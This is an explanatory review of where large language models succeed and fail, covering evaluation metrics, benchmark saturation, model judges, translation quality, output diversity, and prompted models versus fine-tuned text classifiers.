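# Where large language models succeed and fail: writing, inference, abstract reasoning and adapting to new information

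## What does it mean for a language model to succeed or fail at a task?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. People use them to write, translate, program, sort documents and answer questions, and researchers test how well they do each of these things. Models have always done some tasks better than others. The models of 2023 wrote fluent essays but often failed to tell whether one sentence follows from another, which most people would think is easier. Only some of those failures have since gone away. Whether a result counts as a failure depends on how the testers presented the task and what they compared the model's score with.

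### From prediction to answers

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, the model puts out a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (its weights) so that the tokens that really did come next get higher probabilities. Take the input "Review: the soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Verdict:". A trained model might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 and "positive" 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a longer answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

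P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Nobody programmed this model to sort reviews. It sorts them because, in its training text, words like "negative" tend to follow complaints.

A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as on an exam paper, instead of an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the further training that makes a base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

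Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate work before they answer. The idea started as a prompting technique. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers put worked solutions into the prompt, such as the steps for finding that a man with five tennis balls who buys two cans of three then has 5 + 6 = 11. Models then wrote out steps for new problems and got more of them right. Even adding just the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped. Huang and Chang left open whether the models were really reasoning. They also pointed out that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only draw out ability that is already there. Training a reasoning model does change the weights.

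The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle, which is an example and not an experiment. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified every line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning uses extra computing power on every question, and it can also drift off topic or repeat itself.

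### Ways of putting the task

The usual names for test conditions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that was unusually large at the time. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. For instance, it might say "Translate English to French" and then give the word "cheese". In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes some solved cases, such as "sea otter" with its French translation. The paper typically used between 10 and 100 solved cases, as many as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The model's weights don't change in either condition.

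Fine-tuning a model for a single task changes its weights and typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The result is often a fine-tuned classifier, usually a small model that does one job, such as marking reviews as positive or negative. Fine-tuning was the normal way to get good results before GPT-3, and fine-tuned classifiers are still the natural alternative to a general model.

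A model's score depends on the condition it is tested in. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the same GPT-3 model got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot condition was sometimes "unfairly hard", since an instruction such as "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" leaves even a person unsure what the table should contain. A model can therefore fail zero-shot because it guessed the wrong format. But even with several examples in the prompt, GPT-3 struggled on a test of whether one statement follows from another. A fine-tuned classifier, by contrast, can score better on the test than it would on the same job elsewhere, because it can pick up accidental regularities in its training examples.

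Tests since then have also involved a harness, the software around a model. It controls which text reaches the model, what carries over from one step to the next, and which tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding".) Whether a model can correctly name the winner of yesterday's election depends almost entirely on whether the harness includes a search engine. Two published scores for the same model may therefore come from rather different systems.

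### What a score can be compared with

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest rule is accuracy, the share of items a system answers correctly. A score means little without a baseline, which is usually the score of random guessing, a fine-tuned classifier, an average person or an expert on the same items.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 pairs of sentences, and the task is to mark each pair as "follows", "contradicts" or "neither", with the three labels equally common. A language model gets 400 pairs right, or 80%. Random guessing would get 33%. People hired online get 76%, trained linguists get 95%, and a small classifier fine-tuned on 50,000 similar pairs gets 91%. (All of these figures are invented.) The model's 80% is a success for a company that has no labelled data and needs only rough sorting, but a failure for a company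 that already runs the classifier, because the model is less accurate and costs more to run.

The sample size and the mix of labels could also change how we interpret the score. With 500 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 points, so the model's lead over the people hired online is barely larger than chance variation. And if 80% of the pairs had been labeled "neither", a program that always answered "neither" would have matched the model's score.

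*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human baselines out of its definition of saturation because they are often missing or inconsistently measured. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level yet reached, that the test no longer separates them. A benchmark on which models match people is therefore not saturated if it still separates the best models.

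To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by an estimate of the noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of test items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which ranges from 0 to 1. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88% give an index of about 0.82, which counts as high. If the fifth-best score were 82%, the index would be about 0.07.

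By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study showed high or very high saturation. I would not rely on the exact count. The formula uses the square root of n to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. When the team used n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less. The index also measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so a benchmark can get a high value even when all the leading models are stuck at 40%.

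Models may score near 100% on a benchmark (saturation) without having the ability it is meant to test. The test items may have been in the training data (contamination), or the test may measure something narrower than its name suggests (a problem of construct validity).

### The verdict of 2023

In July 2023, Chang, Wang and colleagues at Jilin University, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions published *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They ran no new experiments, but reviewed published tests and sorted the findings into what models did well and where they could fail. The models tested, none of which was a reasoning model, included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT (a version trained for conversation) and GPT-4, and Google's chatbot Bard.

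On the side of success, Chang and colleagues put:

- generating fluent and precise text
- sorting text by sentiment (is this review positive?) and by topic
- using context, so that a response fits what came before it
- arithmetic and logical reasoning, translation and question answering

Their list of failures was longer. The entries on language, reasoning and new information were:

- natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and representing the disagreement among human readers over such cases
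- judging how similar two events are in meaning, and telling meaningful short phrases from nonsense
- abstract reasoning, or working out a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case
- complex contexts, which tended to confuse the models
- real-time information, and rapid adaptation when circumstances change

The list also covered images, social bias, invented facts, sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and languages with non-Latin scripts or little training text.

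These lists became a handy summary of what language models could and could not do, but some of their entries had little evidence behind them. The list of failures cites only one study each for natural language inference, event similarity, abstract reasoning and confusing contexts, and only one review for real-time information.

The baselines also differ between findings. ChatGPT did well at natural language inference compared with GPT-3.5, an older model, while another study found language models poor at the same task. GPT-4 did badly on nonsense phrases compared with people, though much better than GPT-3.5. On social knowledge, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a far smaller model, beat large models working zero-shot. That result is much stronger evidence about whether to fine-tune than about whether large models lack social knowledge.

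Question answering is a real example of the 80% problem. Chang and colleagues call the models' performance on it "flawless" in one passage. In another, they report that GPT-4 and Microsoft's BingChat correctly answered just over 80% of the questions in two collections, and they treat the rest as room for improvement.

They said that all these conclusions depend on specific datasets. They also expected that as the models got stronger, some of the limitations would ease and new ones might appear. The two lists are best read as a record of what particular models did on particular tests, mostly in the first half of 2023.

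Models have become far more capable since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a speed-up in several measures of capability around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, with evidence mostly from programming and mathematics. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists several once-demanding tests as "legacy" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Writing for the testing organisation METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Performance is still uneven, but the weak spots are in much more demanding work than in 2023. According to Newsroom America's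 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

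## How good is the text that models write?

Chang and colleagues began their 2023 list of successes with fluent and precise text. The word "fluent" covers several qualities, and a model can have some without the others. If a newspaper reports that a town council voted 7 to 5 to close the library, a model's summary might read "The council voted unanimously to close the library." That sentence is grammatical and coherent but unfaithful to its source. Changing "unanimously" to "narrowly" would make it faithful, but it would still be factually wrong if the newspaper had miscounted and the motion had lost. Readers can judge variety only by comparing many texts. If a thousand people ask for a poem about the closed library, every poem may be decent even though nine hundred open with the same image of dust settling on the shelves.

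### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores compare a model's text with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, the standard score in translation for many years, works in three steps. A program lists every run of one, two, three and four words in the model's text. For each length, it computes the share of runs that also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and marks the result down if the text is too short:

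BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares. B is 1 if the model's text is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the model's text. ROUGE, which is more common for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text.

Metrics that count shared words can score a false summary above a true one. Suppose the reference is "The council voted narrowly to close the library". A false summary that replaces "narrowly" with "unanimously" shares 7 of the reference's 8 words, 5 of its 7 two-word runs, 3 of its 6 three-word runs and 1 of its 5 four-word runs, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.50. A true summary, "By a slim margin, councillors decided to shut the library", shares only "to", "the" and "library". Its BLEU score is 0 because it has no three-word run in common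 with the reference. Extra references or a correction for zeros can reduce the problem, but these metrics still reward shared wording rather than shared meaning. This did less harm when systems produced broken sentences, which usually match nothing in the reference. It matters much more when most outputs are good and differ from the reference in word choice.

Newer metrics are neural networks trained on people's ratings of earlier translations. Some need no reference and score a translation against its source. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of three such metrics. The team was building substitute references for the 2026 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, because ten of its language pairs had no human translation. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, and for each document the team kept the candidate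 that ranked best on the metrics. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, for which models have far more training text. The Russian was fluent and scored better on the metrics than correct Kazakh. The team fixed this by using a language detector to find candidates in the wrong language and subtracting a penalty from their scores.

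Even among usable translations, the metrics were poor at identifying the better one. Kanojia and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of the 2025 competition entries. Given two translations of a passage, the metrics gave the higher score to the one raters preferred in 56% to 58% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. Developers can also tune a system to score well on a metric. The organisers of the 2025 competition warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose among many candidate translations. They replaced it with a human ranking.

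### Asking people, or another model

People can mark errors and give each text a score, or they can simply choose between two answers. Preference votes of the latter kind are quick to collect, and public leaderboards turn them into ratings with a formula borrowed from chess:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. But voters have to judge all the qualities of a text in one choice. A voter who likes an answer's tone may never check its facts, and longer or neatly formatted answers can win for reasons that have little to do with content.

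Voters also disagree a lot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent ratings or choices for each of many answers to open-ended requests, 31,250 in all. For some pairs of answers, the votes were spread almost evenly over the options, so their average doesn't reflect any particular voter's preference.

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers often use a model as judge. They give it the request, one or more answers and a list of criteria, and it returns a score or a choice. For the 2026 translation competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*) had a model write a series of refined translations of each passage. Model judges then compared every pair of candidates, and the team submitted the one with the most wins. On the 2025 test, this worked clearly better than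 scoring each candidate separately.

To test whether a model judge can replace people, researchers usually compare its scores with a pooled human label, such as the median of several raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) showed how this comparison makes the judge look better than it is. If six people score a text 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 (invented numbers), two of them picked at random differ by 1 point on average. Any one of them differs from the median of the other five by only half a point on average, because the median smooths out individual quirks. Testers who compare the judge with the median, but the humans with each other, therefore give the judge an easier target.

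He and colleagues reanalysed three collections of human ratings from software engineering: 1,163 summaries of program code, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to a program) and 124 code snippets rated for readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Raters of the commit messages judged, among other things, how well each message explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages where raters disagreed most, GPT-4 reached 0.63 against the pooled label. Human raters reached 0.57 when the team compared each one with the median of the other five, and the difference from GPT-4 was within chance variation. The usual comparison would make GPT-4 the better judge, because it uses the raters' agreement among themselves, which was only 0.40.

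Testing on contested items favors the judge. Researchers pick these items because the raters' scores diverge, which lowers the raters' measured agreement but not the judge's. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo beat the humans by 0.43 at judging whether the summary covered the content. The team then put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were contested. That rater had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

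Across all items, the best judge from each original study fell short of the human baseline in all nine comparisons (the team counted Java and Python summaries separately), although in two the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. On the reasons for changes, for example, they scored 0.60 to 0.64 over all messages, compared with 0.75 for the much older GPT-4 and 0.78 for a held-out person. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, since the team reused a prompt that the original researchers had picked because it worked best for that model. The results cover only short texts about software, but they are a good reason to distrust claims that a model judge "matches human agreement" unless someone has computed how well one person matches the rest of the panel.

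Jiang and colleagues studied ordinary requests instead of code. Their model judges' ratings also tracked average human ratings less closely where people disagreed or where answers were about equally good. They did not compare this drop with the drop for a held-out person's ratings, so part of it may come from the same selection effect.

### Grammar and coherence

Testers can measure grammar by having people mark errors or by checking whether a model picks the correct sentence from a pair. In English, leading models now make so few plain grammatical errors that these tests rarely separate them, but this doesn't hold for every language. *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), an August press release from the data company TrainAI, reports such scores in some languages on M-GATE, the company's new test, which was made by linguists and covers 30 languages. TrainAI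 is promoting its own test, and a model that chooses the right form may still write badly, so I would take this only as a hint that fluency in English is a poor guide to fluency in other languages.

Coherence is harder to measure, because it belongs to a whole document. Partly to capture it, translation researchers have moved from rating single sentences to rating them in context. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of this approach in which raters scored ten translation systems on real documents and on incoherent ones assembled from mixed material. If the ratings captured coherence, the ranking of the systems should have changed, but eight of the ten kept the same rank or moved by one place. The systems may barely differ in coherence, or raters may miss it because they are focused on sentence-level errors. In either case, a high document-level score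 is weak evidence that a model can keep a long text coherent.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

Translation is a convenient test of faithfulness because the source determines what the translation must contain, and models can be compared with professional translators. At WMT, raters mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100. The organisers then group together systems whose results differ too little to rank them.

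Machine translation systems had passed the human reference on accuracy by the 2024 competition, at least in the part of its output that was re-examined. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes a more detailed rating procedure applied to eight of the competition's entries, including the human reference. The official ratings for that sample had put seven of the eight in a single cluster, while the new procedure separated them into seven clusters. The order of the systems depended on the procedure and the quality measured, so no single system was best.

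The result was broader in 2025. According to the translation-software company Localazy's account of the official findings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top system for 14 language pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in 10 of them. Human translations made the top cluster in only 6 of 15 pairs.

"Human translation" here means the reference that the organisers commissioned, and a good translator with more time might do better. Some evidence on this comes from the 2026 competition, whose organisers encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of translating from scratch (WMT, 2026). Some language pairs had a human translation of one kind or the other. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives a model judge's ranking of the entries in 21 language pairs. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, well below the best systems.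 Human-edited machine translations had an average rank of 1.3 and came first or second in all six pairs where they appeared.

So a person editing a machine's draft may still improve on the best machine. Or the judge may favour translations that stick closely to the structure of the source, as edited machine output tends to, and penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. We would need human raters to tell which explanation is right, because the ranking alone is consistent with both.

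The 2026 competition was also more demanding because systems had to follow instructions about tone, glossaries or file formats, and WMT counted a failure to do so as a translation error. The organisers planned to include every main entry except broken ones and to have raters compare several translations of the same text side by side, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. The entries included the substitute references that Kanojia and colleagues had built. Raters scored these level with the strongest systems when they came from leading models such as GPT-5.5, but up to 17 points behind when the selection had chosen a weaker model's translation.

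Models lag further in languages with less text online. For each passage in their sample of the 2025 competition, Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people had rated best. These averaged 98.9 points for English into Simplified Chinese, 88.9 into Estonian and 83.4 into Icelandic. Raters may be stricter in some languages than in others, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but raters evidently found faults in even the best Icelandic translations.

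Summaries are harder to grade than translations because a summary has to leave things out. Testers usually split each summary into separate claims and check whether the source supports each one. The error rate depends heavily on whether they count claims or summaries. In a hypothetical example, if a model writes 100 summaries with eight claims each, and 20 of the summaries contain one unsupported claim, then 2.5% of claims are unsupported but 20% of summaries have an error. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2.5% rate, even though readers would find an error in one of every five summaries.

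People also find it harder to agree on whether a summary covers what it should. For the code summaries that He and colleagues reanalysed, three people rated how well each one conveyed the content. All three agreed on the score for 51% of the Java summaries and only 32% of the Python ones, so a small difference between two systems on such a scale probably means little.

Testing factual accuracy requires a further check, against outside evidence instead of the source text. When an answer has no source document, the tester has to find evidence for every claim, which takes much longer than comparing two texts. Word-overlap scores and preference votes don't include this check, and a model judge without access to evidence can't do it reliably because it may make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. Success at translation doesn't show that a model is factually accurate, since a false statement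 can be translated perfectly.

### Do models all write the same thing?

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known study of variety in model output. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 requests that real users made to chatbots and that have no single right answer. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The main results cover 25 of the models.

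To compare answers, the team turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text, built so that texts close in meaning get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some answers were identical. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

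As a guide to the similarity scale, Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they don't present this as a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic, a length and a style, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but pairs above 0.8 are about two to three times as common as in the stricter baseline, a much smaller gap than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

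In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues later asked 15 more recent models for 50 metaphors each and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2%. So one idea dominates, and the many others are rare. I find this more damning than two clusters would be, although time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

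None of this shows that models are less varied than people. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and a thousand people asked the same question might also mostly say "river". Other evidence suggests that writing with AI does reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that generative AI made individual pieces of writing more creative but the collection less diverse. Both can happen because the same suggestion can improve each story while making the stories more alike. A reader would have to see several of the stories to notice the similarity.

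### Can better prompts restore variety?

Jiang and colleagues changed how the software picks each next token, and most of the similarity remained. They argued that changes to training should be part of the solution, so that users don't have to adjust settings. But they did not test any such change, and the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about whether other remedies would work.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, rewording the request. They tried five alternative prompts on 12 topics and 15 models, again with 50 answers each. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, another told the model to avoid whatever most models would say, and a third began by describing the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the measured variety of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, which had the largest effect, the number of independent directions in which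 the pooled answers differed rose from about 44 to 120.

More directions need not mean more ideas, because unusual vocabulary also spreads embeddings out. So the team had a model sort the answers by their core idea and computed an effective number of ideas:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. Two equally common ideas give N = 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4. With the poet prompt, N rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea did lose ground, from 48% of the answers that could be sorted to about 35%. But the share that could not be sorted roughly doubled, from 20% to 39–45%, which makes both figures hard to interpret. And nobody checked whether the startling metaphors were any good. Prompting clearly changes the wording and probably weakens the favourite idea. It has not been shown to produce more good ideas.

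### Where models stand against people

The strongest evidence that models can write as well as people comes from translation between widely used languages, where the best models match or beat reference translations that professionals write from scratch. The evidence is weaker for less widely used languages, and a human editor may still improve the best drafts. Models are still somewhat less reliable than a single human rater at judging other people's writing, at least on texts about software.

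There is no human baseline for variety yet. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one by paying people online to answer three of the prompts, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

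## Can models sort text by sentiment and topic?

Text classification means giving each text one or more labels from a fixed list, as an email program does when it separates spam from other mail. Sentiment analysis classifies text by the opinions or feelings it expresses. In its simplest form, it labels reviews as positive or negative. Chang and colleagues counted sorting by sentiment and by topic among language models' successes in 2023. Companies use such labels to route complaints, and social scientists count them to compare, for example, how hostile different parties' tweets are.

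### Accuracy and F1

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 product reviews report a safety defect, and a model has to find them (the numbers are invented):

| | Model answers "defect" | Model answers "no defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Review reports a defect | 10 | 40 |
| Review reports none | 10 | 940 |

The model labels 950 reviews correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. But it misses 40 of the 50 defects, and a program that always answered "no defect" would also score 95%. The F1 score exposes the problem. It combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that really report a defect (10 of 20), with recall, the share of real defects that the model finds (10 of 50):

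F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

The F1 for "no defect" is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, 0.63, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

### The tests of 2023

A model can sort texts like the cold-soup review without special training because labels such as "negative" or "sport" are common words. It also usually needs no outside facts, because the evidence for the label is in the text.

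In *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and three other models on up to 500 texts from each of 26 datasets. They compared these models with T5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned separately on each dataset. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, ChatGPT scored 94.2% zero-shot, meaning with no examples in its prompt, and T5 scored 93.9% after training on 22,500 reviews. On grading business reviews on a five-point scale, ChatGPT scored 52.4% and T5 scored 65.6%.

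The gap was wider on structured tasks, where a model must pair each opinion with the aspect it concerns. From "The pasta was superb but the service dragged", it should extract (pasta, superb, positive) and (service, dragged, negative). On one set of restaurant reviews, ChatGPT had an F1 of 40 (out of 100) on such triplets, while T5 had 65 after training on only 1,266 examples. ChatGPT beat T5 on one of the ten structured datasets, 76 to 73, but that score looks like a fluke because it dropped below 60 when the prompt included worked examples.

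Part of the gap came from the scoring, which required an exact match, so "the pasta" would count as wrong if the label was "pasta". Zhang and colleagues had people judge a sample of the answers by the original annotation rules. These judges accepted 58% of the triplets, while 27% were at least as good as the official label in a blind comparison. The judges accepted only 27% of the answers to a harder version with four elements, so strict scoring did not explain the whole gap.

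ChatGPT also did well against people paid to label texts. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared them on 6,183 tweets and news articles, labelled for relevance, topic, stance and how they framed an issue. ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of MTurk crowd workers, and it cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the crowd price. Its labels were also more consistent than those of trained annotators, but consistency is weak evidence of quality, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Later work reviewed in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) found models less dependable on subjective labels.

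### Prompted models against fine-tuned classifiers

Outperforming crowd workers is a weak test for a company that already has labelled data, because it could train a classifier instead. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared trained classifiers (BERT and two related models) with prompted models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both zero-shot and few-shot) on four standard English datasets. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach and the range of running costs.

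| Dataset | Training texts | Best classifier | Best prompted model | Classifier cost per million texts | Prompted cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 labels) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (short film comments, 2 labels) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 labels) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
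| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries, 14 labels) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

Claude scored highest only on IMDB. The classifiers had their clearest lead on news topics, probably because the borders between topics are partly conventional. A story about a software company's share price could go under business or technology, and a classifier can learn from 120,000 examples which one the dataset's makers chose. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of both prompted models and might do better, but there is little room left for improvement on these datasets.

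The cost figures cover running the models but not collecting the labels. Gilardi and colleagues' figures imply that crowd workers cost about nine cents per label, or $2,250 for 25,000 film reviews. At that price, a company would have to classify about two million reviews before the best classifier became cheaper than zero-shot Claude.

It may need far fewer labels, though. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many a classifier needs to overtake Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. It needs no training examples from the user. The team trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on growing numbers of labelled texts until it was clearly ahead:

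| Task | Labels in the dataset | Jev, macro-F1 | DeBERTa with all training data | Training texts needed to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and offensive speech | 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 100–250 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 250–500 |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1,000–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2,500–5,000 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | more than 14,939 |

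The classifier needed more examples on tasks with more labels and on tasks where Jev was already good. On the last two tasks, each text came with only 18 to 22 options, always including the right one, so neither system had to choose among all 64 or 150. The counts leave out the hundreds or thousands of labelled texts that the team used to choose training settings, so a real project would need more labelled texts than the table shows.

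A third option, fine-tuning a small language model, did better than DeBERTa when there were few labelled texts. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on the same tasks. With 100 labelled texts it beat Jev on hate speech and financial sentiment, and with 2,500 it was ahead on all five tasks, though only barely on the last. Fine-tuning combines what the model has already learned about words with the dataset's own label definitions.

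Small language models vary a lot in how well they classify text without fine-tuning. On the zero-shot benchmark in *BTZSC* (2026), Qwen3-4B had an average F1 of 0.65, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, scored in the mid-0.40s.

Companies can also run a cheap classifier on everything and pass the doubtful cases to a large model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used this method to sort survey answers by topic, sending the old GPT-3.5 only the answers on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.5. This gave an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. The method depends on the classifier being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, which isn't guaranteed. In the hate speech test by Iqbal and colleagues, the fully trained DeBERTa was at least 90% confident on about half the texts and wrong on 16% of those. Jev was wrong on 33% of the texts where it was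 that confident.

### Specialist categories, rare labels and sarcasm

Some labels have a meaning that their names don't convey. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) used the Global Terrorism Database, in which human coders assign each incident to one or more of nine attack types. It compared prompted models with two small classifiers trained on 170,623 earlier incidents. One classifier, ConfliBERT, had also trained on a large collection of texts about conflict, while the other was a general-purpose model. On a sample of 2,000 incidents from 2017 onwards, ConfliBERT got 79.7% entirely right and the other classifier got 75.8%. Among the prompted models, Gemini 3 Flash got 65.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 got 56.5%.

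The gap between the prompted models and the classifiers depends on the category. For bombings, which words like "explosion" and "detonated" make easy to identify, Gemini's F1 was 0.95, level with the classifiers. For "Unknown", the three prompted models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the classifiers scored 0.61 and 0.65. Coders use "Unknown" when a report lacks the details that would settle the type. A model has to learn from examples how much detail they considered enough, but the prompt only listed the categories. Definitions or a few labeled examples might have helped, but Meher did not try them.

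Rare labels also hurt classifiers. Hijackings make up 0.4% of the recent incidents, and the general-purpose classifier had only 613 earlier ones to learn from. Its F1 on hijackings over the full test set was 0.37, compared with 0.70 for ConfliBERT. Meher reports a macro-F1 of 0.602 for Gemini and 0.580 for the general-purpose classifier, even though Gemini failed almost completely on "Unknown". These scores don't support his conclusion that no prompted model matched any fine-tuned one. Without "Unknown" and bombings, Gemini averages about 0.63 on the other seven types and the classifier about 0.52. A prompted model may therefore be the better choice for a rare label with a plain meaning, because it doesn't need many examples of that label.

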